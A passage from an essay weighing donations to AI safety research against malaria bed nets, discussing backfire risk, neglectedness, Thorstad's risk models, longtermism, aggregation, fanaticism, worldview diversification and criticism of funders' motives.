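Safety research can also make things worse. Davis notes in Jacobin that several lines of research meant to make AI safe have mainly made it perform better. One is reinforcement learning with human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The model then does more of what its users want, which makes it easier to sell. Dickens, commenting on Hazem's estimate, thought that much past safety research had done harm in this way. He advised people not to enter the field until they could explain why earlier work had backfired and how theirs would be different. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn of an AI catastrophe, agreed that the hard part is having a positive effect at all. He thought even useless research does harm, because it draws attention away from better work.

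People worried about AI may also have sped it up by talking about it. NunoSempere observes that people from the AI risk community were involved in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these companies' success attracted less scrupulous imitators. Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that lobbying over existential risk had provoked a backlash against all AI regulation, including rules on fraud and fake pornography that might otherwise have passed.

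The break-even calculation has to include the chance that a grant raises the risk. Suppose a grant has a 70% chance of lowering the risk by 10 in a million and a 30% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected cut is 4 in a million, enough to match $100 million of nets if every life counts the same. If the chance of harm is 40%, the expected cut is only 2 in a million and the nets do more good. At 50% the expected cut is zero, however dangerous AI may be and however soon it is coming. Rethink Priorities included a chance of backfire in its model and ran it 150,000 times with randomly chosen inputs. Even with that many runs, when the model allowed for a long human future, the average result switched between positive and negative from one set of runs to the next.

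Defenders answer that past harm is not an argument against new work. Governments and investors already know that AI is powerful, so another safety paper will hardly alert them. This argument is persuasive about publicity but less so about research, because a new technique can still make the next model easier to sell. A donor can lower the chance of harm by choosing work that developers can't easily turn into a better product. NunoSempere thinks interpretability is fairly safe in this respect, but Davis lists it among the research that has improved performance.

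### Is the field still neglected?

Davis's other objection in Jacobin is that investment in Anthropic shows the field is no longer neglected, but this confuses money for building AI with money for safety. The safety field had only about 1,100 people in September 2025, according to a count Hazem cites.

A better version of the objection is that the average result of past AI safety spending is a poor guide to the next grant, because donors fund the most promising projects first. Coefficient Giving expects its AI safety grants in 2026 to be about six times what they were in 2024. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* applied the same reasoning to researchers, arguing that if 1,000 of them have some chance of averting a disaster, 500 would have had much more than half that chance.

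Modellers often assume that each doubling of effort achieves about the same amount. On that assumption, when a budget grows sixfold, an extra dollar buys about a sixth of what it did before. NunoSempere's median estimate would drop from 150 times break-even to 25 times, which still favours AI, but an estimate of three times break-even would fall to half of break-even. The field may also be shorter of people than of money, since Coefficient Giving's AI team is understaffed. Hazem reports that applications to the MATS training programme grow by 80% a year while the number of working researchers grows by only 25%, and takes this as a sign that good researchers are hard to replace. But the growth in applications could equally mean that if one person turned down a job, someone else would take it.

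Davis therefore has a point about the trend. The case for spending the first $100 million a year was stronger than the case for adding the tenth, unless the danger has grown at least as fast as the budget.

### Thorstad's argument about later centuries

Longtermists also reply to all these doubts that humanity could last for millions of years. If so, the 8 billion people alive today are a tiny part of what a catastrophe would destroy, and AI risk spending would need to cut the risk by far less than 2.5 in a million to match bed nets. Thorstad argues against this reply in *High risk, low reward*, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Public Affairs*. He accepts for the sake of argument that future people count fully and that a donor should maximise expected value.

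His simplest model has two quantities. Each century of human life has the value v, and in every century there is the same risk r that humanity dies out. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) ÷ r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries, because humanity probably won't last much longer than that. At 0.1%, it is worth 999 centuries.

Suppose someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks as they were. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r, and survival is worth v ÷ r, counting the century itself and everything after it. Multiplying the two gives

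f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v.

Thorstad shows that if humanity faces the same risk every century, the value of halving this century's risk does not depend on how high the risk is. Halving it from 20% to 10% is worth half a century of human life, and so is halving it from 2% to 1%. In the first case the donor prevents a likelier disaster, but the future they save is expected to be ten times shorter. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than one century of human life. Under this assumption, a higher risk is no reason to value the work more, though people who think humanity is in great danger usually treat it as one.

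His result can be applied to the break-even calculation. If the population stays at 8 billion and the risk stays at 20% per century, a catastrophe now would destroy an expected 4,000 billion years of life, about 15 times the 260 billion that people alive today would lose. Counting future people would then lower the threshold from 4.6 to about 0.3 in a million. This is a real advantage for AI work, but far smaller than the factor of millions that longtermists often have in mind.

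Longtermists usually answer that the danger won't last. In what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, humanity faces high risk for a few centuries, while it learns to handle powerful technology, and is much safer afterwards. He extends the model to cover this. If the perilous period lasts N centuries, a fractional cut of f in this century's risk is worth

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × S,

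where S is the value of the future once the danger has passed. The first term can never exceed one century. The second can be enormous, but it shrinks quickly as N grows, since humanity has to survive every perilous century to reach the safe ones. The table gives the value, in centuries of human life, of removing a tenth of this century's risk when the perilous risk is 20% per century.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
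|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (never falls) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

Reducing existential risk therefore has astronomical value only if the danger passes soon and the later risk is extremely low. Thorstad doubts both. Carl Sagan and Toby Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but Thorstad finds no detailed account of how wisdom would reduce the risk a thousandfold. Settlements on other planets, which some writers expect to protect us, would help against asteroids. But Ord puts all natural risks this century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six for existential risk overall, and a few colonists on Mars would probably not stop an AI that had taken over the Earth.

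The argument Thorstad takes most seriously is an economic one by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which societies choose to spend more on safety as they get richer, until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the danger in Aschenbrenner's model comes from consumption, whereas most of the risks people fear come from new technology. He adds that safety technology can itself be dangerous. For example, equipment for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it.

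His critics reply that a donor only needs to give the time of perils some chance. According to *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, his conclusion holds only for someone who thinks there is almost no chance that risk ever falls to nearly zero. By his own figures, if a donor gives a 5% chance to the bottom left case in the table and otherwise expects constant risk, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about eight centuries on average, 80 times as much as under constant risk alone. *Extinction risk and longtermism* makes a similar point about the level of risk. If yearly risks of 0.1% and 0.01% seem equally credible, humanity's expected survival is the average of 1,000 and 10,000 years, and most of that comes from the lower risk estimate.

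The critics are right about the averaging, but nearly all the value now comes from the 5%, and a donor has to decide whether to let such an unlikely possibility outweigh lives they could save today. Thorstad's argument also has an important gap. In a footnote, he sets aside the possibility that AI itself might end the time of perils, for example by giving one well-run authority the means to prevent every other catastrophe, because the question was too large for his paper. Many people who fund AI safety hope for something like this. He also concedes that some work on existential risk may be worth its cost for the benefit of people alive today, in which case his models give little reason to stop it.

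## May deaths now be weighed against an uncertain future?

The published estimates are rough, but most put AI work ahead of bed nets even for a donor who counts only people alive today. Some critics would object even if the estimates were exact. They think it is wrong for a donor who could save a child from malaria to let her die for the sake of a safer future, however large the benefit. The phrase "uncertain future" covers two complaints, that the people who would benefit don't exist yet and that the benefit may never come, and an argument for one may not support the other.

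### Who benefits, and how surely

| | Benefit nearly certain | Benefit uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | A large malaria net campaign | Work on an AI disaster feared within ten years |
| People not yet born | Money left in a secure trust | Work on an AI disaster feared in 2150 |

Helping people who don't exist yet can be fairly reliable. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) gives the example of Benjamin Franklin, who in 1790 set aside £1,000 each for Boston and Philadelphia and locked up a quarter of it for 200 years. By 1990 Boston's fund had grown to almost $5 million. Health donors also help people who don't exist yet. GiveWell's large grant of May 2026 pays for nets in the DRC up to 2029. Some of the children who will sleep under them had not been conceived when GiveWell made the grant, but hardly anyone thinks those children count for less.

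If dangerous AI arrives within a decade or two, most of the people it endangers are alive now. In that case, a critic who objects only to putting future people ahead of present ones has little reason to oppose work on AI risk.

A donor who pays for nets in Ituri can still be fairly sure that the nets saved some children, though the donor will never learn which ones. A donation to AI safety research will most likely prevent no deaths, but it has a very small chance of helping to save everybody.

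### The case for putting the far future first

Greaves and MacAskill base their argument mainly on the interests of people not yet born. They hold that in today's most important decisions, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, which they define as everything from about a century from now, and does much more good there than in the near future. They treat bed nets as roughly the best way to do good with money in the near term, saving one life per $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

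For AI, they assume, as a cautious minimum, a 0.1% chance this century of a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction. They also estimate that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. Together, these figures imply that $1 billion lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000, so each $100 lowers it by one in a trillion. The table shows the value of that $100 reduction for different numbers of people at stake. The last row, added here, applies their figures to people alive today.

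| People at stake | Lives saved by $100 of AI work | Compared with nets |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (main estimate) | 1 trillion | 40 trillion times as many |
| 10¹⁸ (low estimate) | 1 million | 40 million times as many |
| 10¹⁴ (restricted estimate) | 100 | 4,000 times as many |
| 8 billion (alive today) | 0.008 | a third as many |

The restricted estimate assumes that humanity stays on Earth for a million years, with 10 billion people living in each century. The larger estimates allow some chance that people will settle space or that computers will be conscious.

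On these figures, nets save three times as many living people as AI work does, so the case for AI work depends entirely on people not yet born. But Greaves and MacAskill chose 0.1% as a floor for the risk, and report that experts tend to put it at 1% to 10%. At 6%, the same $100 would save about 0.5 present lives, nearly 20 times as many as nets. So whether a donor needs to count future people to favor AI work depends on how dangerous they think AI is.

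Greaves and MacAskill make similar calculations for asteroids and pandemics. On the restricted estimate, further work on either does less good than bed nets, and only work on AI still does more. But they admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence in the case of AI.

None of this shows what a donor must do, since people aren't always obliged to do what would be best. Greaves and MacAskill argue that when the stakes are very high, and the best option neither violates anyone's rights nor requires a large sacrifice from the person choosing, that person ought to choose something close to it. In support, they point out that few people agree with Kant that one may not lie even to save a friend's life, and that in wartime people may have to give up freedoms they could insist on in peace. A donor who has already decided to give the money away, and is only choosing where, seems to meet these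 conditions.

### People who may never exist

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. If humanity died out, the people who would have lived later would never exist, so they could not be worse off. Someone who holds such a view can ignore the first three rows of the table but not the last, because an AI that killed everyone would be very bad for the 8 billion people already alive.

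Greaves and MacAskill concede that the case for preventing extinction may need a more controversial view about the value of future lives. They reply that AI could do lasting harm without causing extinction. A dictator might use it to crush all opposition and then hand power to an AI with the same aims. The many people living under that regime would presumably be worse off than people in a freer world.

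A strict holder of the view can answer that any change that large would also change who meets whom, and therefore who is born. The people born under the dictatorship would not have existed without it, so they can't complain that it made them worse off. But the same reasoning applies to climate policy, which also changes who is born, so governments would have almost no duty to prevent the damage expected after 2100. Greaves and MacAskill think this conclusion is clearly wrong, and a critic who wants more spent on both malaria and the climate should be uncomfortable with it.

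Someone who cares only about people now alive need not favour nets either. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) argues that an AI which destroyed humanity would probably go on to build a civilisation of its own. He therefore counts the loss as the deaths of the 8 billion people now alive, and weighs it against the benefit to the billions whom AI might cure or make rich. He would accept a year's delay to AI to cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay to cut it by one point, because he estimates that nearly a billion people would die during that decade from diseases and ageing that AI might have cured.

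Barnett thinks extinction is very unlikely and concludes that AI should be developed faster. Someone who shared his concern for people alive now but put the risk of extinction at 6% could just as consistently fund safety research. A person-affecting view leaves out the astronomical numbers of possible future people, but a donor who holds it still has to compare the risks to people who exist.

### A child and a million small chances

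Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, objects to adding up gains and losses across people, and sets aside whether future people count. She imagines a bystander who sees a man lying unconscious on a railway track. The bystander can stop the train, making all its passengers slightly late, or let it run him over. Curran thinks the bystander must stop the train however many passengers there are, even if their small losses would add up to more than the loss of his life. She argues that no one experiences the total, and that weighing a delay against a man's death fails to take seriously what he stands to lose.

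The same reasoning applies to small risks. Suppose a child has severe malaria and will die without treatment. For the cost of that treatment, a donor could instead lower a million people's risk of dying in an AI disaster by five in a million each. In expectation, the treatment saves one life and the AI work saves five.

Someone who refuses to add up people's claims compares them one at a time. The child stands to gain the rest of her life, while each of the million gains a 0.0005% better chance of keeping theirs. A less strict view allows adding up smaller claims if each is serious enough to compete with the larger one. Curran tests for this by asking whether a person could permissibly refuse to bear the smaller burden to spare someone else the larger. A passer-by would be wrong, for example, to refuse to cross a road to save a choking child because of a tiny risk of being run over. A 0.0005%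 risk of death is roughly that of cycling 175 miles, according to figures that Greaves and MacAskill cite. If each of the million would be obliged to accept that risk to save the child, their claims don't compete with her claim, and no number of them can outweigh it.

A donor might instead consider what eventually happens to people, in which case it matters whether the million people face separate risks or a shared one.

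| | Expected lives saved | Chance of saving anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the child | 1 | nearly 100% |
| Cut a million separate risks, as on the roads | 5 | about 99% |
| Cut one risk that the million share, as with AI | 5 | 0.0005% |

If the risks are separate, the donor can tell the child's parents that other people would have died had the money gone to her. The donor can't honestly say this when the risk is shared, because almost certainly no one else would have died. Curran concludes that people who are sceptical about adding up harms across people should treat the child in the shared case, whichever way they assess the risk. In her own example, a donation could either treat ten dying patients or halve a one-in-a-million risk from AI to a country of 100 million people. The AI option saves 50 lives in expectation, but she argues that the sceptic must still treat the ten.

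Curran considers the reply that many dangers are far larger than one in a million. She answers that the strength of each person's claim depends on how much the donor can reduce the risk, however high it was to begin with. Another reply is to treat all the possible deaths as serious claims, add them together, and only then discount for their improbability. She objects that this would rule out a new flight path that saved many travellers time but put one islander at a tiny risk from a falling plane.

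Net campaigns fit Curran's argument less neatly than treatment does. The $9.6 million campaign in Ituri protects about 300,000 children and prevents about 2,500 deaths, so each child's chance of dying falls by about 0.8 percentage points, or one in 120. At NunoSempere's median price for reducing AI risk, the same money would lower everyone's risk by about 36 in a million. The AI work would save more than 100 times as many lives in expectation, but each child under a net gains about 230 times as much as any one person gains from the AI work. Curran's reasoning can therefore favour nets even when the expected number of lives saved strongly favours AI work.

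Refusing to add up claims across people can also count against nets. A patient who will die without a million-dollar operation has a far stronger claim than any one child whose risk falls by one in 120, so someone who never added up claims would pay for the operation and leave thousands of children without nets. *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?* (Moreno, 2022) traces the debate to the philosopher John Taurek, who challenged the idea that numbers matter at all. A donor who agrees with Taurek has little reason to use GiveWell's cost per life saved.

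A critic can avoid this result with a more moderate view. One in 120 is a serious risk of death, which few people would be obliged to accept for a stranger's sake, so the children's claims may compete with the patient's and be added together. Their risks are also largely separate, so the donor can expect to save many of them. Critics who prefer nets on these grounds need to allow claims to be added together within global health and explain why the same doesn't apply to AI risk. They can do so using Curran's distinction between separate and shared risks.

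### Does it matter whose life it is?

Johann Frick, another philosopher, has worked out what contractualism implies about risk. Contractualists hold that an action is right if the person acting could justify it to each individual affected. Curran argues in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* that this view is largely incompatible with longtermism. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) explains Frick's version with a case in which a virus will kill a million children unless they get one of three vaccines.

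- Vaccine 1 saves every child but paralyses one leg.
- Vaccine 2 gives every child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death.
- Vaccine 3 leaves 999,000 children in full health and fails for 1,000 whom the doctors can already name.

Frick judges each option by the prospects it gives each child beforehand. Suppose a life in full health is worth 10, a life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Vaccine 2 is then worth 9.99 to every child, so a doctor can tell each of them that it was in their interest. Nobody can say the same of Vaccine 3 to the 1,000 children it will not protect. Frick therefore prefers Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 1, and Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3, although Vaccines 2 and 3 both lead to about 1,000 deaths.

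Rüger objects that this gives too much weight to what the doctors happen to know. If they had tested the children for Vaccine 3 and then lost the records, the same children would die. But Frick would then have to permit the vaccine, since every child would again have a 99.9% chance of surviving.

In another of Rüger's cases, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes and will either shoot the one behind weak glass or disfigure the other 25, whose lives would then be worth 9.5 instead of 10. If everyone can see who is behind the weak glass, contractualists save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected value is slightly higher with the shooting (about 9.62) than with the disfigurement (9.52), so Frick's view requires the shooting. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should decide whether she lives, and it is hard to disagree.

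Donors shouldn't prefer one cause merely because they can picture who benefits. Charities put children's faces on their leaflets, but people who pay for bed nets can't name the children they will help, just as people who fund AI safety can't name those who would die in a catastrophe. The two causes differ in how much a donor can do for each person and how likely it is that anyone benefits.

### How far the limits on adding up go

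Greaves and MacAskill reply that people often have a duty to act even when doing so makes only a tiny difference to any other person. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could barely change anyone else's prospects, and the same is true of someone deciding whether to vote or cut their carbon emissions. Yet at least some of these people ought to act, and the obvious reason is that the combined stakes for everyone are so large. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because none of these people gives up a chance to save many identified lives.

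Judging each grant on its own has a weakness. If everyone working on AI safety together halved a 6% risk, each living person's risk would fall by three percentage points, more than three times the reduction a net gives a child in Ituri. But if the same effort were split into thousands of grants, each grant would give each person almost nothing. Someone who applied Curran's test to every grant separately would reject them all, and with them a project that would have given each person a strong claim.

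Curran is not fully confident in the result. She notes that her reasoning would also rule out much ordinary protection against natural disasters. She still thinks a plausible theory should require saving the man on the track and at least permit work on catastrophic risks, but she suggests that no consistent theory may do both. Her argument gives donors a respectable reason to choose nets, but little support for telling others that it is wrong to fund AI work.

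### Tiny chances of vast gains

Suppose you can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many people in expectation, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand will die. Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that, for any sure thing and any chance, however small, some prize is large enough to make the gamble better. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, extends the definition to disasters, so that for any bad outcome, a tiny chance of some sufficiently terrible outcome is worse. Greaves and MacAskill consider fanaticism one of the most plausible places for their own argument to fail.

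Harris's *Summary*, a short guide to the debate, gives an example closer to the choice donors face. One charity hands out mosquito nets and will very likely save a life with £1,500. Another hopes to simulate brains on computers so that valuable life can continue indefinitely, though its staff admit that this is probably physically impossible. A fanatic gives to the second charity if the value of success is large enough.

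Most people would buy the nets, but it is hard to state a rule that lets them. Greaves and MacAskill describe an argument by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas that starts with a thousand lives saved for certain. Exchanging that for a 99% chance of saving ten thousand seems good, and so does exchanging that in turn for a chance of about 98% of saving a hundred thousand. After some 1,400 such exchanges, the chance is below one in a million. Someone who accepts every exchange, and who thinks that if A is better than B and B is better than C then A is better than C, has to prefer the last gamble to the thousand certain lives. The alternative is to pick a step at which even an immense gain is no longer worth a 1% cut in the chance.

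Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, describes further problems with rejecting fanaticism. Someone who rejects it may have to let the choice between two gambles depend on what happened in ancient Egypt, which neither gamble can affect. They may also have to rank gambles one way while knowing that they would rank them differently if they learned more. Wilkinson finds fanaticism highly plausible by comparison. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, grants that the intuitions against fanaticism have great appeal but argues that no one can satisfy them in full generality. But a critic of AI spending may need only a defensible limit that covers the case at hand.

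Whether AI work falls beyond such a limit depends on how much the donor gives. Greaves and MacAskill observe that nobody calls it fanatical to wear a helmet for a 35-mile bicycle ride, where the risk of death is about one in a million. By their estimate, $1 billion spent on AI safety has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, which is ten times as large. At the same rate, a $10,000 donation has a one-in-ten-billion chance. Spent on nets at $5,000 per life saved, the same donation would have about an 86% chance of saving at least one child, assuming each child's survival is independent.

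A critic could therefore accept spending on AI risk by governments and large foundations, yet think it fanatical for a schoolteacher to give her savings to the same work. But if 100,000 such donors each ignored a chance that small, together they would give up $1 billion worth of protection. The schoolteacher is in much the same position as a voter, and whether she should consider her own chance of making a difference or the donors' combined effect is unsettled.

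The objection is weaker if timelines are short, because the case for AI work can then rest on people alive today. Counting only them, AI work could save at most 8 billion lives, but a donor who thinks the danger is substantial doesn't need to count quintillions of future people to justify the work. The charge of fanaticism fits best when the danger is small and only the size of the far future makes the work look worthwhile.

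### Ignorance of the far future

Barnett has a simpler reason for leaving out the far future. Housing policy researchers have plenty of data and still disagree about what a policy will do over 20 or 30 years, so he does not believe anyone could know the effects of slowing AI over billions of years. An example from Greaves and MacAskill supports his view. Someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future would probably not have thought of hastening the scientific revolution, and might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence.

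Greaves and MacAskill answer that nobody can do better than act on what they have reason to believe at the time, and that it would be overly pessimistic to think AI safety work is as likely to do harm as good. Yudkowsky and Dickens, who both take the danger from AI very seriously, are less confident that the work is more likely to help than harm. Greaves and MacAskill also calculate what someone would have to believe for bed nets to be the better use of money. If the future is restricted to 10¹⁴ people, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and $1 billion prevents only 0.001% of such catastrophes, then $100 of AI work saves 0.001 lives. They call that combination of assumptions unreasonable, but admit that this is contentious.

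The long-run effects of global health work are also hard to predict. A child who survives malaria in Ituri may have children, and within a few centuries her survival will have affected who exists across much of the world. Some of these effects may be random, like those of a shopping trip, which Greaves and MacAskill expect to cancel out on average. But others may be systematic. When fewer children die, parents may choose to have fewer, and a healthier country may grow richer, burn more fuel and train more scientists. No one knows whether these changes would make the year 2500 better or worse. Greaves and MacAskill leave such effects out of their figure for nets. They allow that nets could turn out to be the best way to improve the far future, though they doubt it.

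Critics who raise this objection have to apply it to bed nets as well as AI work, since both have effects that nobody can foresee. If donors should disregard those effects, they are left comparing what each does for people over the next few decades, and AI work may still do well if advanced AI arrives soon. If donors should take the effects into account, nets are no longer a safe choice.

Some donors prefer nets because the odds are better known. In a problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg, one urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another contains red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. Some philosophers defend this preference, but Greaves and MacAskill consider it irrational. They argue that even if it were rational, it wouldn't favour nets, because an altruist should care about uncertainty in how the world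 goes, not uncertainty in how much difference they personally make.

Suppose, in the urn example, that you will already receive $100 if someone draws a red ball from the unknown urn, and you are offered a free bet that pays $100 on black. If you place it on the known urn, you still don't know your overall odds. If you place it on the same draw from the unknown urn, you are certain to win $100. Similarly, the world already faces a risk from AI of unknown size, and work that lowers this risk might make the future less uncertain. This is a fair reply to a donor who simply dislikes unknown odds, but not to one who suspects the work does nothing.

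### What the poor are owed

Thomas Pogge, a philosopher who has written about poverty since the 1990s, rejects the assumption in the arguments so far that donors are rescuers who may give their money to any cause. He argues that rich countries help keep people poor, for instance by buying oil and minerals from whoever holds power, which rewards coups, and by lending to dictators whose citizens must later repay the debt. In his view, people who profit from these arrangements owe something to those harmed by them.

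Debts, unlike gifts, are owed to particular people. If a mining company poisons a village's water, it can't make up for the harm by funding asteroid detection, even if the asteroid work would save more lives. Greaves and MacAskill's argument leaves room for this objection, because it applies only when the best option violates no serious constraint. If part of a donor's fortune rightfully belongs to people impoverished by how it was made, giving that part to AI research might violate such a constraint.

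It is hard to show who owes what to whom. A government that props up a dictator has a clearer debt than a software founder whose company never dealt with him. Even a clear debt may not require bed nets, since the people harmed might prefer fairer mineral contracts or the cancellation of loans. The debt is also limited, and once the donor has paid it, the rest of the money can be spent on other things.

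Justice is also a reason to reduce the risk from AI. A farmer in Ituri would die in an AI catastrophe along with the shareholders of the companies that caused it, but she had no say in the risk and will probably see little of the profit. Critics who appeal to justice therefore need to explain why the harms of trade and lending should take priority over the dangers of AI.

### Singer's warning

Singer (2021), in *The Hinge of History*, worries that once people regard extinction as humanity's overriding concern, present problems can seem almost insignificant and almost any measure that improves the odds of survival can seem justified. He recalls that Lenin and Stalin used Marx's vision of communism to justify their crimes, although Marx never contemplated such a regime. Singer doesn't accuse today's longtermists of condoning atrocities, but he advises them to reduce extinction risk in ways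 that also help people now. He suggests that relieving poverty and educating people are about as likely to help at a turning point in history as almost anything else.

Readers on the EA Forum objected to both halves of Singer's argument. One thought it extremely unlikely that fighting poverty reduces extinction risk as effectively as work aimed at that risk, and said Singer needed to explain why he believed otherwise. Another said an opponent could have used the same argument against the young Singer, warning that anyone who counted the suffering of billions of farm animals might come to justify terrible things on their behalf. Someone else replied that a morality with firm rules against atrocities would be safer than one that forbids them only because of their consequences. Greaves and MacAskill accept something close to such rules, and argue that people can nearly always pursue long-term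 good without breaking them.

Singer's historical warning is a good reason for rules of that kind, but choosing one charity over another doesn't break them. His practical advice is weaker, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if the best way to relieve poverty were also among the best ways to prevent an AI disaster. If the danger is close, AI safety could pass his own test, which is that the work should also serve people now and in the near future.

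Greaves and MacAskill note that their appeal to the stakes is very similar to the principle behind Singer's drowning child example, that people ought to prevent something very bad when they can do so without giving up anything morally significant. Anyone who applies that principle to AI has to acknowledge that a malaria programme is obviously a significant thing to give up.

### Every budget leaves someone to die

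*Is AI Safety Rather Speculative Long-Termism* (Oxford Political Review, 2019) argues that donors should support AI safety even if the money comes from the Against Malaria Foundation and GiveDirectly, and accepts that some suffering will go unrelieved as a result. It disputes Singer's view that the chance of an existential catastrophe is small, and claims the danger from AI is high enough to justify the choice.

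Defenders can add that every funder with a limited budget leaves someone to die. When GiveWell buys nets for one province, it can't spend that money in another, and the programmes just below its funding bar would save children too. If it were always wrong to let someone die whom one could have saved, every GiveWell grant would be wrong.

This shows that letting people die is not by itself enough to condemn a donor, but not that every way of dividing the money is equally defensible. GiveWell can tell parents in a province without nets that the money saved more children elsewhere, and it can show them trials and surveys. An AI donor can tell them only that the money may have made everyone, including their own children, slightly safer. Whether that is good enough depends on how well the donor has tested their estimate of the benefit and how readily they would change course if it proved wrong.

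### Dividing the money between outlooks

A funder who finds several of these arguments plausible may not want to base the whole budget on any one of them. Worldview diversification means dividing the money between moral outlooks the funder takes seriously, and spending each share as well as possible by the standards of that outlook. Karnofsky set out the policy for Open Philanthropy in 2016. Coefficient Giving's separate budgets for health and wellbeing and for catastrophic risks follow the same idea.

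The policy stops the view with the largest numbers from taking the whole budget. Suppose a donor is 99% confident that only people alive today matter, and gives a 1% chance to Greaves and MacAskill's view with its restricted estimate of the future. If the donor averages over the two views, $100 spent on nets is worth about 0.025 lives, while $100 spent on AI risk is worth at least 1% of 100 lives, or one life. AI risk then gets the whole budget because spending on it looks at least 40 times as valuable, even though the donor is nearly sure that the view behind it is false. If the donor instead splits the money in proportion to their confidence in each view, nets get 99%.

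Dividing money between the two fields also has practical advantages. Funders tend to make the best grants in any field first, so two medium-sized budgets may do more good than one very large one. A funder that stays active in both fields also keeps the staff and knowledge it would need if it changed its mind.

A policy of dividing money between health and catastrophic risks leaves the hardest decisions open, beginning with how large each share should be. Open Philanthropy's 2023 cut came partly from reconsidering those shares, and the policy gives no way to tell whether the old ones or the new ones were right. If the funder revises the shares whenever one outlook seems more persuasive, health programmes get little of the protection the policy was supposed to give them.

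If AI timelines are short, the people AI threatens are mostly alive today, so a donor who cares only about the living also has reason to consider AI work. AI work could then receive money from the share meant for present people as well as from its own, unless the funder reserves the first share for well-tested programmes. Reserving it protects health programmes from uncertain estimates, and no longer has much to do with whether future people count.

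Small donors get less from the policy. Someone giving $1,000 hardly affects how the movement divides its money, so they can put the full $1,000 into whichever cause they think is underfunded.

Dividing the budget between global health and AI risk also won't satisfy a critic who thinks the donor owes part of it to the world's poor. If a foundation owed them $100 million and gave them $60 million, it would still owe them $40 million, however fair the split seemed and whatever it achieved with the rest.

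## Who gains from the shift, and where AI wealth goes

Some critics suspect that the people who moved money towards AI risk had something to gain. Two of the friends who advised Holden Karnofsky when he made AI a priority for Open Philanthropy, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, later co-founded Anthropic. Karnofsky now works there and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, was an early investor. In November 2026 Anthropic went public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its founders have promised most of their shares to charity, so defenders can answer that the world's poor may also gain.

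### The complaints about motive

Jacob Davis argues in Jacobin that EA, judged by where its money goes, mostly maintains an insular subculture around the tech industry. In his view, AI safety grants let funders spread money among people like themselves. He points to Coefficient Giving's grant totals and to the many conferences, think tanks and fellowships on AI safety. He also notes that the funding platform Manifund recently gave an administrative job to Caroline Ellison, who was convicted over the fraud at FTX.

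The totals show how much went to AI, but not whether the recipients were friends of the funders or whether better applicants missed out. Outsiders can't easily check, because Coefficient Giving now lists only selected grants on its website, as a commenter noted in a forum discussion started by Dalva. Any specialised field also looks somewhat closed. Malaria researchers, for example, mostly review and hire other malaria researchers. AI researchers' salaries are a normal cost of the work if it makes AI safer, but if it doesn't, only the researchers benefit. The insularity charge therefore depends on Davis's other claim, that the problem isn't tractable.

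Olvera replies that AI safety now has its own training programmes, and that many people with no interest in EA join because they worry about AI. That makes the field less insular than Davis suggests, although much of its money still comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving. In 2025, Coefficient Giving conceded that its share of AI safety philanthropy was too large and asked other donors to correct its blind spots.

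Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, doubts the character of the effective altruism movement. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and warns that its share sale will bring the movement billions of dollars. Most of the evidence is about how the movement behaved the last time it was rich. William MacAskill encouraged Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, to make a fortune to give away, and Bankman-Fried is now serving 25 years in prison. The parent organisation of the Centre for Effective Altruism bought a mansion in Oxfordshire for $18.5 million. At $5,000 a life, that sum would have saved 3,700 people, though the buyer could recover some of it by selling the house. These are good reasons to want audits and independent directors, but they aren't evidence about when AGI will arrive.

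Kathleen Stock, also a philosopher, argues in *Effective Altruism’s big payday* (Stock, 2026) that utilitarians can easily persuade themselves that what suits them is good for everyone. For instance, if winning over one billionaire would bring charities a fortune, utilitarians could justify a private jet that impresses billionaires as a charitable expense. She retells a former Anthropic employee's account of being asked in a job interview whether he would give two-thirds of his shares to charity. He said yes, unsure whether the job depended on it, and left the company before receiving any shares. Stock allows, however, that most of the staff seem sincere.

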